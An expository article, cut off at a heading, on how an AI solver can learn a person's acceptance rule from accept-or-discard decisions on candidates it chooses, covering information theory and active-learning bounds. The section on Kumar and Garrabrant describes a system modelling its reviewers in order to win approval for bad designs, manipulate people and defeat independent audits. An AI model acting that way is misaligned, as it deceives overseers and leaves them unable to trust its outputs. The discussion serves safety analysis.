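# When a solver chooses which solutions to show: accept-or-discard decisions as queries about human goals

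## What an accept-or-discard decision reveals about the person deciding

Many AI systems that solve problems for people propose a solution, which a person then keeps or discards. Each decision gives the system some information about that person. How much it gives depends on which solutions the person sees, and a system that chooses them to learn from the responses can learn much more than one that shows only its best work. Machine learning researchers study this kind of choice as active learning, and statisticians study it as Bayesian experimental design. In both fields, the person answering normally knows that the system is asking questions, but someone reviewing proposed solutions may not.

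Suppose a city planner uses an AI system, the solver, to design a mass transit network. Each network the solver proposes is a candidate, and the planner's choice to accept or discard it is a decision. The planner's acceptance rule is the function that determines which of all possible networks they would accept. One planner might accept any network that puts every home within 400 metres of a stop. Another might care only about the average journey time, and a third might accept almost any network that spares a certain neighbourhood. The planner's rule is unknown to the solver. The solver's hypothesis space, H, is the set of rules it treats as possible, and |H| is the number of rules in that set.

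A planner's acceptance rule reflects their goals but is not identical to them. For example, a planner who wants short journeys may discard a fast network because its map was cluttered, or accept a slow one because its summary gave only off-peak times.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) provides the standard formal model of this situation. A learner must identify an unknown set from a list of possible sets. In a membership query, the learner names one element and finds out whether the unknown set contains it. If the elements are transit networks and the unknown set contains those the planner would accept, then each candidate shown to the planner is a membership query. Angluin counts each answer as one bit of information. A yes-or-no answer can provide at most one bit, and many decisions provide much less.

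### How much one decision tells

The bit comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, who took the word from J. W. Tukey. It is the information in one yes-or-no answer whose two outcomes are equally likely. For other odds Shannon used entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before it happens. If the planner accepts a candidate with probability p, the entropy of the decision in bits is

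h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This is zero when the response is certain and reaches its maximum, 1 bit, at p = ½. At 90% it is 0.47 bits.

Entropy measures uncertainty about the decision, and a decision can have high entropy while revealing nothing about the planner's goal. Suppose the solver gives 70% probability to a planner who wants speed and 30% to one who wants coverage, meaning stops near every home. Suppose also that the planner accepts some candidate 70% of the time whatever the goal, because acceptance depends on something unrelated, such as whether the planner has read the cost annex. The decision has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so it is hard to predict, but either response leaves the probabilities of the two goals unchanged. The decision therefore carries zero bits about the goal. Shannon proved that, in general, learning one thing never increases the average uncertainty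 about another, and leaves it unchanged only when the two are independent.

The right measure is mutual information, the average amount by which the decision reduces uncertainty about the goal or rule behind it. In 1956 Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built a measure of this kind on Shannon's work, for experiments whose object is to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used a form that is easy to compute:

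information = (entropy of the decision) − (average entropy the decision would have if the solver already knew the rule).

The second term removes the unpredictability that would remain even for a solver with a perfect model of the planner. Three candidates with the same overall acceptance rate illustrate its effect.

| Candidate | Accepted if the goal is speed | Accepted if the goal is coverage | Accepted overall | Entropy of the decision | Information about the goal |
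|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.88 bits | 0 bits |
| B | 85% | 35% | 70% | 0.88 bits | 0.17 bits |
| C | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |

Anyone who counted only acceptances would see no difference between them. Accepting candidate B raises the probability that the goal is speed from 70% to 85%, and discarding it lowers that probability to 35%. A single decision on candidate C settles which goal the person has. If the two goals had been equally likely at the start, that decision would have yielded a full bit of information. C would then have been a halving candidate, meaning one that about half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by probability, would accept.

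The subtraction matters in practice. Houlsby and colleagues describe an older method that selects questions by unpredictability alone, and point to toy demonstrations in which it repeatedly picks questions whose answers are merely noisy. Their own criterion favours questions on which the remaining hypotheses each give a confident answer but disagree with one another.

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) explains that expected information can be defined for almost any quantity of interest, so a figure in bits means little until one knows which quantity it describes. If goals influence decisions only through the acceptance rule, a decision can never carry more information about the goals than about the rule, and it may carry much less. The figure also depends on the solver's model. A solver whose hypothesis space omits the planner's real rule will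 still produce exact-looking figures, but they will describe the wrong set of possibilities.

### Choosing candidates, and adapting to the answers

Candidates can reach the planner in three ways. One is passive presentation, which ignores what the planner's decisions would reveal. For example, the solver might show networks in order of predicted ridership or in the order it finished them. The decisions still carry information, but how much is left to chance. They reveal very little if each candidate is one that nearly all planners would accept.

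Under pool selection, the solver picks from a fixed supply, say 200 networks that have already passed the engineering checks. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, illustrates the benefit of choosing which items to label with a toy problem of 400 points in two overlapping groups. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labels reached 70% accuracy. With 30 labels on the points whose group was least certain, it reached 90%. The advantage was smaller on a real task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, where accuracy after 30 labels was 81% against 73%. Settles also describes a version in which items arrive one at a time and the learner keeps or drops each before seeing the next. For a solver, this is pool selection without the ability to look ahead.

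The third way is synthesis, in which the solver constructs any candidate it likes. This gives it the most freedom, but it can produce candidates that people cannot judge usefully. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which people labelled images of handwritten characters that a learning system had generated. Many of the images were hybrids that resembled no character. A transit network designed only to separate hypotheses about a planner's goal could fail in the same way. A planner who finds the network absurd will discard it whatever the goal, so the decision reveals nothing about that goal. This problem does not arise when the answers come from physical experiments instead of human judges. King and colleagues built a "robot scientist" that designed and ran its own yeast experiments, and Settles reports that it cut the cost of materials 100-fold compared with random experiments.

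Pool selection and synthesis are less distinct for a solver than in these examples, because the solver usually generates the pool itself. Selection for information includes both, whenever the solver chooses candidates because the accept-or-discard decisions on them will narrow the hypothesis space.

The ability to choose candidates is separate from the ability to adapt to earlier decisions, though people often confuse the two. Rainforth and colleagues call a series of experiments static if the experimenter fixes all of it upfront, and adaptive if each step can use the results so far. The experimenter can still choose a static series carefully.

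Suppose the planner's rule is a limit on the longest walk to a stop, and H contains 16 possible limits: 50 metres, 100 metres and so on up to 800. An adaptive solver first shows a network whose longest walk is 450 metres, which half of the limits allow. Each response halves the number of limits that remain, so four decisions find the planner's limit. A solver that must hand over its whole list before the first response needs 15 candidates, because telling each limit from the next takes a different candidate. *Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (2010) contains the general version, in which binary search over 2^k thresholds on a line takes k queries and a fixed list needs about 2^k.

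Adaptation helps so much here because the questions are restricted. Lecomte, Ódor and Thiran (2020), in *The power of adaptivity in source identification with time queries*, point out that adaptation has no advantage if the questioner can ask about any subset of the possibilities and the answers are free of noise. The questioner could then number the 16 limits from 0 to 15 in binary and ask for each digit. Four questions would again be enough, and the questioner could write them all down beforehand. But to ask for the last digit with a transit network, the solver would need a candidate that planners accept at every second limit and discard at the ones between, and no walking distance has that property. A solver therefore has the most to gain from seeing each decision before it picks the next candidate when its candidates can test only a few of the possible subsets.

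To select adaptively, the solver updates its probabilities after each decision and applies the same formula again. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) still uses Lindley's measure in this step-by-step form, with a neural network that picks each experiment based on the history so far. The network is trained to maximize the information gained over the whole sequence, because the most informative next question does not always begin the most informative sequence.

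### Why some researchers want solvers that know little about people

In the 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave reasons for caution about systems that quickly work out what their users want, even though such a system sounds like a good product. Kumar worked at DeepMind, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they wanted more research on ways to build it safely without models of human preferences and judgement.

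Their argument starts by distinguishing actual preferences, which are what people want upon reflection, from approval, which is what looks good to people with limited time and information. Approval is only a proxy for actual preferences, and human models, as they use the term, capture that proxy. One of their examples is an accurate machine-learned model of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes, which is almost a learned acceptance rule.

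Kumar and Garrabrant also give the transit case, in which engineers run an AGI system in a sandbox on data from an invented city, then on more outlandish data to see whether it holds up. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments, and the engineers must decide whether to run the system on the real city and build the result. Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends largely on whether the system models people. If it models transit but not its reviewers, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it also models what reviewers approve of, it can win approval with a bad design that looks good, which may be easier to produce than a good one. The reviewers are badly placed to notice, because they check the design with the same judgement the system has modelled, so their audit is no longer independent. Kumar and Garrabrant also describe this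 as an increase in mutual information between the system's outputs and the process that audits them. They compare it to a student who revises from past tests, whose rising scores become weaker evidence of knowing the material.

They had other reasons. A bug in a system that knows a great deal about human preferences could do more harm than a bug in one that knows only puzzles. Their simple example is an objective with its sign reversed. A system that knows about people can also manipulate them more easily, because it can predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. If it stores their values accurately, outsiders have something to threaten. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer. It might also contain goal-directed parts that nobody intended, though they thought the added risk of this was small.

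The audit argument bears most directly on accept-or-discard decisions, and Kumar and Garrabrant saw part of the connection. Even if the system has no model of humans, engineers who spot a flawed design will reject it, debug the system and look again. Over many rounds, this selects for designs that get past the reviewers, whether or not they are good. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation because the pressure comes from the auditing and repair around the system. They consider it weaker, and so less worrying, than optimisation inside a system that has its own model of the reviewers.

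The post does not analyse query design. The rejected designs in its outer loop are the ones that went wrong, and nobody picked them for what a rejection would reveal. The rejections reach the system only through the engineers' repairs. The outer loop looks less harmless if both conditions change. A solver that receives each decision as data, and chooses candidates for what it can learn from the decisions, could use the loop to build the model that its designers left out, and then optimise against that model internally.

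Leaving out all human information is hard in any case. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that solvers without human models may be less useful, and they do not claim that their arguments are decisive. They also describe implicit human models. A transit design task can hardly avoid describing riders, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. Such traces could give a solver its hypothesis space. For example, a specification that mentions walking distance and waiting time already includes two things planners care about, and a solver could easily list possible trade-offs between them.

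Suppose a solver starts with no human data, such as text, records of behaviour or ratings. It has a hypothesis space H of possible acceptance rules and a starting probability for each. It shows a candidate, observes the decision, updates the probabilities and shows another. The question is whether it can recover a model of its user from the decisions alone, and how many it needs before the remaining rules agree on nearly every candidate it might propose. In favourable cases, this number grows only with the logarithm of |H|. The solver would then have a model of approval, but this may not reveal the user's actual preferences, because two planners with different preferences and the same acceptance rule would make identical decisions however many candidates they were shown.

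## How few decisions can identify a goal when the solver chooses the candidates

Ten accept-or-discard decisions have 1,024 possible outcomes, because each decision doubles the number of possible sequences. If the solver's hypothesis space H contains more than 1,024 acceptance rules, at least two of them lead to the same ten decisions, so the solver cannot tell them apart. In general, k decisions can distinguish at most 2^k rules, so a solver that must always find the right rule needs at least log₂|H| decisions in the worst case.

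Choosing each candidate based on earlier responses does not get around this limit. Any strategy forms a tree, with the first candidate at the root, one branch for accept and one for discard, and the next candidate at the end of each branch. A tree with k levels of candidates has at most 2^k endpoints, and each rule needs its own endpoint. Choosing candidates at random hardly helps. Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, gives a bound only one question lower, log₂|H| − 1, for a randomized learner that only has to be right three times in four.

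The bound grows slowly with the number of rules. Identifying one rule among a million takes at least 20 decisions, and one among a billion takes at least 30. Bshouty gives an example close to the solver's situation, in which a restaurant owner offers a customer samples of meals the customer has never ordered and tries to learn the customer's tastes from as few samples as possible.

### What prior knowledge of people saves

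If some rules are more likely than others, the solver can plan for the likely ones first. The average number of decisions is then at least the entropy of the prior (the solver's starting probabilities). *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard result that, with a known prior of entropy E and a free choice of yes-or-no questions, the best strategy takes an average of at least E but fewer than E + 1 questions.

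Suppose there are 1,024 possible rules, and the solver knows from other planners that 16 of them are common. It gives those 16 a combined probability of 90%, shared equally, and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 1,008. The entropy of this prior is about 5.1 bits, compared with 10 bits if all the rules were equally likely. The solver can come close to 5.1 decisions on average by first showing a candidate that only the 16 common rules accept, then repeatedly halving the group that remains. This takes 5.6 decisions on average, though a planner with an unusual rule may need 11, one more than if the solver had treated all the rules as equally likely.

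A solver with no human data, the kind Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, lacks that advantage. If it treats all rules as equally likely, it also needs at least log₂|H| decisions on average.

These figures apply only when the solver can ask about any group of rules it likes, which is rarely possible with candidates. Suppose the solver is 98% sure that a planner's walking limit is 450 metres, with 1% each on 400 and 500. The entropy is only 0.16 bits. One decision would nearly always be enough if some network appealed only to planners whose limit is exactly 450 metres, but no network does. The solver has to show one network with a 450-metre walk, to rule out the lower limit, and another with a 500-metre walk, to rule out the higher one. Dagan and colleagues use a three-item example of this kind to show that comparisons alone can require up to E + 2 questions on average. Adding questions of the form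 "is it exactly this one?" restores the guarantee of E + 1.

### Generalized binary search

The standard way to approach the lower bound is generalized binary search, which repeats four steps:

1. Give each remaining rule a weight, equal to its current probability.
2. For each available candidate, add up the weights of the rules that would accept it. Show the candidate whose total is closest to half.
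3. Delete every rule that the planner's decision contradicts.
4. Rescale the weights that are left and go back to step 2, until one rule remains.

If decisions have no noise, this is the same as choosing the candidate whose decision gives the most information. The planner's rule then determines every response, so the information in a decision equals its entropy, which is highest when accepting and discarding are equally likely.

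Suppose a planner accepts any network that costs no more than a certain ceiling. The solver considers 1,024 ceilings equally likely, from $1 million to $1,024 million in steps of $1 million. The real ceiling is $300 million. The first three rounds go as follows.

| Round | Ceilings still possible ($ million) | Cost of the candidate ($ million) | Ceilings that would accept it | Decision | Ceilings left |
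|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,024 | 513 | 512 | Discard | 512 |
| 2 | 1 to 512 | 257 | 256 | Accept | 256 |
| 3 | 257 to 512 | 385 | 128 | Discard | 128 |

Seven more rounds leave 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. The solver has found the ceiling in ten decisions, and no method can guarantee fewer.

The procedure is greedy, meaning that it picks the best candidate for the current round without looking ahead. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, explains why this can take more decisions than necessary. The rules might form several clusters, each easy to search once the solver knows which one contains the right rule. It would then be best to find that cluster first, but a greedy solver can pass over the candidates that do this because they remove fewer rules at the start. Using a very uneven prior, Dasgupta constructs spaces of 2n + 1 rules in which the best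 strategy averages fewer than three decisions and the greedy one averages at least n/2.

There is also a limit on how badly the greedy strategy can do. If the best strategy needs Q decisions in the worst case, some candidate must remove at least about 1/Q of the rules whichever way the planner responds, since otherwise Q decisions could not remove enough of them. The greedy strategy shows the most even candidate, which removes at least that many. The same holds at every later stage, so the greedy strategy needs at most Q ln|H| decisions, as Bshouty proves. When the rules are equally likely, Dasgupta proves that its average number of decisions is at most 4 ln|H| times the best possible average. These guarantees are weak. With 1,024 rules and a best strategy that needs ten decisions, the worst-case bound allows 69.

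Candidates can also differ in how long the planner needs to judge them. A one-page sketch takes minutes and a full proposal may take a week. Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025), in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, handle this by choosing the question that eliminates the most hypotheses on average per unit of judging time. They prove that the expected total time is at most 8(1 + ln|H|) times the minimum possible, for any judging times and any prior. An efficient method that always got below a factor of about ln|H| would solve problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.

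Few decisions for the planner can still mean a lot of computation for the solver. The solver checks every rule against every different candidate, so the work in each round grows in proportion to |H| times the number of candidates. In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) analysed a method that avoids this exhaustive check. The learner draws two of the remaining rules at random, looks at the next item in a random stream, and asks about it only if the two rules disagree. They proved that for some natural classes of rules the prediction error falls exponentially with the number of questions, as it does in binary search. The method still needs a way to draw random rules that fit all the earlier answers, which can be hard.

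### When a good split is always available

A set of possible cost ceilings is easy to halve because the ceilings are ordered. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, asked what could replace that order and found two conditions under which the number of queries the greedy procedure needs is within a constant factor of log₂|H|.

The first condition is that the solver can move between candidates in small steps. Two candidates are k-neighbours if at most k rules give different decisions on them. A problem is k-neighborly if the solver can get from any candidate to any other by moving only between k-neighbours. For cost ceilings, k is 1. For example, only the planner whose ceiling is exactly $300 million decides differently on a $300 million network and a $301 million network.

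The second condition is balance. Write h(x) = +1 if rule h accepts candidate x and −1 if it discards it, and let P be any way of drawing candidates at random. Nowak's coherence parameter is

c* = min over P of max over h of |Σₓ P(x) h(x)|.

It is zero if, for some P, every rule accepts exactly half of the candidates drawn from P. It is close to 1 if some rule accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing, whatever P the solver uses. It is zero for cost ceilings because the solver can choose with equal probability between a network that costs nothing and one that costs more than any ceiling. Every planner accepts the first and discards the second.

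Nowak's theorem then limits the number of decisions to

⌈log|H| / log(1/λ)⌉, where λ = max{(1 + c*)/2, (k + 1)/(k + 2)}.

Here λ is the largest share of the rules that can survive one decision. To see why the conditions work, suppose that no candidate splits the remaining rules well. Balance then implies that a clear majority of them accept one candidate and a clear majority discard another. A chain of k-neighbours connects these two candidates, so the majority must switch from accept to discard somewhere along it. Each step changes the response of at most k rules, so the count can jump past the even split only if very few rules are left, in which case removing even one is a sizeable reduction.

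For the 1,024 ceilings, λ is 2/3 and the theorem guarantees that 18 decisions are enough, although ten will do. Nowak attributes the gap to cases where an odd number of rules remain. When three remain, for example, a decision on the best candidate may remove only one.

The conditions also cover rules without a single order. For example, some planners distrust cheap bids as well as expensive ones and accept only costs within a range. If every possible range covers at least a tenth of the scale, c* is at most 0.8. For 1,024 such ranges with no endpoints in common, 66 decisions are guaranteed to be enough. The guarantee weakens as the ranges get narrower, and halving does not work at all if no ranges overlap.

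Other planners might score a network on several features and accept it if the weighted total is high enough. For rules like this, Nowak gets k = 1 and c* = 0 regardless of the number of features, so 1,024 of them again take at most 18 decisions. But his proof uses candidates with arbitrarily extreme features, such as a network with a million stops. If each feature has to stay within fixed limits, the guaranteed maximum number of decisions can grow in proportion to 2^d, where d is the number of features. Transit networks have such limits, so the bound of 18 is optimistic for them.

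### Weaker conditions and broader questions

Small steps are hard to achieve when candidates consist of features that are either present or absent. Suppose there are 45 controversial features, such as elevated track or night closures, and a planner objects to one or two of them and discards any network that contains a feature they object to. There are 1,035 possible rules of this kind. Adding elevated track to a network with no controversial features changes the decision under 45 of these rules, so k is 45 and Nowak's theorem guarantees only that about 323 decisions are enough. Testing the features one at a time would take 45 decisions.

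Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems*, replaced the first condition with a weaker one. Two neighbouring candidates may get different decisions from any number of rules, provided that other candidates can break those rules up. More exactly, for any group of two or more of the rules that separate the neighbours, some candidate must split off at least a fraction α of the group. In the transit case, the 45 planners who object to elevated track mostly differ in their second objection, and networks without elevated track can test that. If c is the share of candidates that every rule both accepts and discards at the least, under the best way of drawing them, then each decision removes at least a fraction

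β = min{c, 1/(1/α + 2)}

of the remaining rules. For the 45 features, α is 1/3 and c is 1/2, so β is 1/5 and the guarantee drops from 323 decisions to about 31. Mussmann and Liang found four kinds of problem in which k is at least half the square root of |H|, which makes the older bound nearly useless, while their own still grows with log|H|.

The best first candidate here is a network with 13 of the 45 features, which 528 of the 1,035 rules accept. A network with one feature would yield only about a quarter of a bit, because 990 rules accept it. Combining features goes back to group testing, which Bshouty traces to Robert Dorfman in 1943. The US authorities wanted to find the few recruits with syphilis without testing each one separately, and mixing many blood samples let one negative test clear a whole group.

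These conditions all ensure that some candidate removes at least a fixed share of the rules, whether the person accepts or discards it. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026) makes the equivalent assumption for questions that narrow down an item's label. It calls a family of queries β-balanced if, for any set of two or more remaining possibilities, some query eliminates at least a fraction β of them regardless of the response. The same arithmetic applies to acceptance rules. If the solver can always find a candidate that removes at least a quarter of the remaining rules, it needs at most 25 decisions to narrow 1,024 rules to one.

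When questions about single candidates cannot split the rules well, questions about a whole region of candidates sometimes can. In *Active Learning with Simple Questions*, Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos (2024) let the learner ask whether every item in a region has a given label. In one of their examples, a hidden straight line separates n points on a plane into positive and negative. Two lines can always cut the plane into four regions that each hold about a quarter of the points, and the hidden line misses at least one region entirely, so the points in that region all have the same label. The learner can find such a region and label its points in at most eight questions, by asking of each region whether its points are all positive and whether they are all negative. Repeating this on the remaining points labels all of them in a number of questions proportional to log n, whereas asking about single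 points can take n questions.

A solver could ask half of these questions by offering a package of networks that the planner must accept or discard as a whole. Accepting the package would show that every network in it is acceptable. Discarding it would show only that at least one is not, so the solver would still need some way to ask whether the planner rejects them all.

### Chosen candidates compared with random ones

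To see how much the choice of candidates contributes, suppose the planner's ceiling is a fraction of the largest possible budget, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. No finite number of decisions can determine the ceiling exactly, so we measure the remaining uncertainty by the length of the interval in which it could still lie.

A solver that always shows the midpoint of this interval halves it each time. After ten decisions, the length is 1/1,024.

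Now suppose the candidates' costs are random. After n decisions, the ceiling lies between the most expensive network the planner accepted and the cheapest one they discarded. If we treat the ceiling as another random point, it and the n costs divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 2 gaps. *A Spacing Estimator* (2026) derives the average gap between random points, which here is 1/(n + 2). The interval known to contain the ceiling consists of one gap on each side of it, so its expected length is 2/(n + 2).

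Ten random candidates therefore leave an interval of average length 1/6, and reducing that average to 1/1,024 takes 2,046 candidates. Most of those decisions are wasted. The chance that the next random candidate falls inside the remaining interval equals the interval's length, which averages about 2% after 100 decisions. In the other 98% of cases, the solver already knows the response.

Freund and colleagues work through the same case and measure prediction error. If the learner guesses a ceiling at random from the remaining interval and uses it to predict the decision on a random new candidate, its probability of error is a third of the interval's length. This averages about 5.6% after ten random candidates and is 0.03% after ten chosen ones. Wang and Dughmi (2026) state the comparison for general accuracy ε in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*. The number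 of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε for a passive learner and to log(1/ε) for one that chooses its examples.

The solver can also get this advantage without synthesizing its candidates. If it has a pool of 2,046 random networks, it can sort them by cost and run a binary search, learning as much from eleven decisions as it would from showing the planner all 2,046. This shortcut is less dependable for rules with more than one feature. Wang and Dughmi show that for weighted scores on two features, a learner restricted to a pool can lose the logarithmic rate that it would keep if it could synthesize candidates.

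A solver can also gain a full bit from every decision and still predict later decisions poorly. Freund and colleagues give an example with two separate thresholds, which could be a planner's ceilings for bus and rail networks. A midpoint question about either ceiling gives exactly one bit, so a solver that considers only information gain has no reason to prefer one. If it uses ten decisions on buses, it knows the bus ceiling to within 1/1,024 and nothing about the rail ceiling. If half of all future networks are rail, it mispredicts about 17% of decisions. With five decisions on each, the error is about 1%, although the solver has collected ten bits in both cases. To predict the planner's responses, the solver has to consider which candidates will come up later, as well as how many rules each decision removes.

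### What adapting to the responses adds

The solver in these comparisons chose its candidates and adapted to the decisions. Comparing it with a solver that must fix its whole list beforehand shows what adapting alone contributes.

According to Bshouty, such a list works exactly when it contains, for every pair of rules, a candidate on which the two rules differ. As with the 16 walking limits, telling each cost ceiling from the next requires a different candidate, so a list for the 1,024 ceilings needs 1,023 candidates.

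Other sets of 1,024 rules need only ten decisions. Suppose a planner may object to any combination of ten controversial features and discards every network that contains one they object to. The solver prepares ten networks, each with a different one of these features and nothing else that anyone would mind. Each decision shows whether the planner objects to that feature, regardless of their other objections. The solver can send all ten networks at once. Waiting for each response before sending the next would not reduce the number of decisions, because it takes ten to distinguish 1,024 equally possible rules.

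| How candidates reach the planner | 1,024 cost ceilings | Ten independent objections |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 1,500 on average | about 29 on average |
| From a chosen list, fixed in advance | 1,023 | 10 |
| Chosen one at a time | 10 | 10 |

In the random row, costs are whole millions from 1 to 1,024, and each network in the last column has one of the ten features. Choosing the candidates accounts for all of the gain when objections are independent. With ceilings, nearly all of the gain comes from adapting, and a chosen list is only slightly better than random presentation.

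Many real cases fall between a fixed list of questions and full adaptation, because a solver may show several candidates together and wait for all the responses. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) measures adaptivity by the number of rounds, meaning how many batches of questions the learner sends. A fixed list takes one round, and full adaptation takes as many rounds as there are questions.

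Even a few rounds greatly reduce the number of networks the solver must show to find a ceiling. With two rounds, it can first show 31 networks that divide the 1,024 ceilings into 32 equal blocks, then 31 more that search the right block, or 62 in all. With five rounds, it needs only 15. It shows three per round, and each batch cuts the remaining ceilings to a quarter, leaving 256, 64, 16, 4 and then 1.

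## When many more decisions are needed

These searches were quick because many of the remaining rules accepted each network the solver showed and many others discarded it. Some goals do not allow this. Suppose a planner has privately chosen one of 1,024 sites for a central interchange and will discard any network that puts it elsewhere. Each network has its interchange at one site, so only one of the 1,024 rules accepts it, and each discard rules out only one site. The solver needs 1,023 decisions in the worst case and, if all the sites are equally likely, just over 512 on average. The first decision then provides an average of 0.011 bits of information, about a ninetieth of what it would provide if half the rules accepted the network.

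Nowak describes a similar case, in which each rule accepts one of N intervals and no two intervals overlap. No procedure can do better than trying the intervals one at a time. He adds that the difficulty comes from the form of the question, since about log₂N questions would be enough if the solver could ask whether the right interval is anywhere within a chosen range. In the planner's case, the solver would have to ask whether the interchange belongs somewhere in the north of the city, which it cannot do by showing a single network.

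### The star number

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, use the star number to measure how badly a set of rules suffers from this problem. It is the largest s for which there are s candidates and s + 1 rules, h₀ to h_s, where each rule hᵢ from h₁ to h_s differs from h₀ on only the i-th of these candidates. If the planner's rule is h₀, each decision on these candidates eliminates only one of the other s rules, so the solver needs all s decisions to eliminate them.

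For the interchange, the star number is 1,023. For cost ceilings it is only 2, because a planner who accepts an expensive network also accepts all the cheaper ones. Only the decisions about the two candidates on either side of the ceiling can change without changing others. If planners accept costs within a range that can be arbitrarily narrow, the star number is infinite. If every range covers at least a fraction w of the scale, the star number is about 2/w, and it is at least 20 when w is a tenth and at least 200 when w is a hundredth.

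Hanneke and Yang proved that the star number, s, determines whether pool selection can keep the number of decisions logarithmic. Let ε be the share of future candidates on which the solver mispredicts the decision. If decisions have no errors and s is finite, the number of decisions needed grows with log(1/ε), even for the least favourable mix of candidates. If s is infinite, the number grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, as it does for a passive learner. A large finite s delays the benefit of the logarithmic rate, because the solver needs at least on the order of s or 1/ε decisions, whichever is smaller. With ranges as narrow as a hundredth of the scale, the solver may need a couple of hundred decisions before the logarithmic rate helps.

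Getting one network accepted is a less demanding task for a solver than learning the whole rule. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies systems that generate many answers with little effort, spend more effort checking each one, and stop at the first correct answer. The relevant quantity is a centred star number, with h₀ fixed as the rule that discards everything. It is 1 for cost ceilings, because any planner who accepts anything accepts the cheapest network. It is 1,024 for the interchange, so looking for an acceptable network is as slow as learning the rule.

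A score that is easy to compute can help if higher-scoring candidates are more likely to be correct. Dughmi and colleagues tested a method that checks the highest-scoring answers first and gradually generates and checks more. It solved all 27 competition mathematics problems for which the pool contained a correct answer. It averaged 155 automatic checks per problem, which is more decisions than most people would make about one problem.

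### Candidates that the solver cannot construct

The star number applies to pool selection, and a solver that can synthesize candidates sometimes does far better. Wang and Dughmi explain why with a three-part figure. The first part shows n points on a line and n rules, each accepting an interval that contains just one of the points. This is the interchange problem again. The second part places the points on a convex curve in a plane, and each rule accepts everything on one side of a straight line. A line can cut off any single point on the curve, so a solver that can ask only about those points is no better off. The third part adds points away from the curve. The accepted side of a line extends well beyond the curve, so many of the remaining rules can accept one of these added points while many others reject it, which makes something like binary search possible.

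Wang and Dughmi report that, for linear rules on two features, pool selection needs on the order of 1/ε decisions in the worst case, while synthesis needs on the order of log(1/ε). For intervals on a line, neither method achieves the logarithmic rate, because every question must be a point on the line.

The same construction works with transit networks. Suppose planners score networks on speed and coverage, and the best possible networks lie on a quarter circle from (1, 0), all speed, to (0, 1), all coverage. The pool contains 1,024 of these, evenly spaced. Each planner weighs the two features differently and sets an acceptance threshold so high that only one network in the pool meets it. Pool selection may take 1,023 decisions. But suppose the solver could show a network with no coverage and a speed of 1.41. Planners who give speed more weight than coverage would accept it and the others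 would discard it, so either decision would halve the possible weights. A different speed would split the planners at a different point, so the solver could find a planner's weights from decisions on about ten such networks. However, these networks are all faster than any that could be built.

A solver that must show valid solutions to the problem it was given is therefore limited in much the same way as one with a fixed pool. It can generate any number of networks, but it cannot show the ones that would reveal the most about human goals if they violate the laws of physics or exceed the city's budget.

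It is still unclear what makes a set of rules easy to learn by synthesis. Wang and Dughmi show that being easy to confirm is not enough. In a set of rules they construct, two well-chosen decisions can confirm a correct guess about any finite list of candidates, but finding the rule takes a number of decisions that grows as a power of 1/ε. If a fixed number of questions can always halve the remaining possibilities, the solver can work out the decisions on any m candidates with a number of questions proportional to log m. Conversely, they conjecture that for infinite sets of rules, a search this fast is possible only if a fixed number of questions can always halve what remains.

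The converse fails for some families of finite sets. In one example, the solver first has to find the right one of n groups, testing one group at a time, and then uses binary search to find the right one of 2ⁿ rules in that group. With n = 10 there are 10,240 rules, and 20 decisions are enough to find any of them. But halving the possibilities at the start takes at least five decisions, and this number grows with n. Wang and Dughmi proved a weaker version of the conjecture. If the search never takes more than log₂m + B decisions, then 2^(B+2) − 1 decisions (seven when B = 1) are always enough to halve the possibilities.

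A rich enough pool can sometimes replace synthesis. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, proves this for rules based on weighted scores, provided that candidates appear in every region of the feature space, however rarely, and do not concentrate on any one flat boundary. The number of decisions then grows with log(1/ε), and only slightly faster than the number of features. The solver computes which candidate it would construct if it could, then waits for a close enough one to appear.

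The drawback is the number of candidates the solver has to inspect. Sharma shows that no limit on inspections set in advance is enough for every supply that meets the conditions, at least for rules whose boundary passes through the origin in three or more dimensions. Even when the features follow a normal distribution, the number of inspections can grow exponentially with 1/ε. Generating candidates with little compute might partly offset this, but it cannot fill a gap in the supply. Sharma constructs a supply that never reaches some directions, and with that supply a pool solver needs on the order of 1/ε decisions however many candidates it inspects. Buildable transit networks also leave a gap, since none of them lies beyond the quarter circle.

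A small pool can work well if planners accept a moderate share of it. Mussmann and Liang consider a pool of networks that lie at the corners of a convex polygon, and linear rules that each accept between a quarter and three quarters of the pool. With 1,024 networks there are 525,312 such rules, and about 60 decisions are enough to find the right one. Without the limits on acceptance, the number of decisions needed can grow in proportion to the size of the pool.

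### Decisions with random errors

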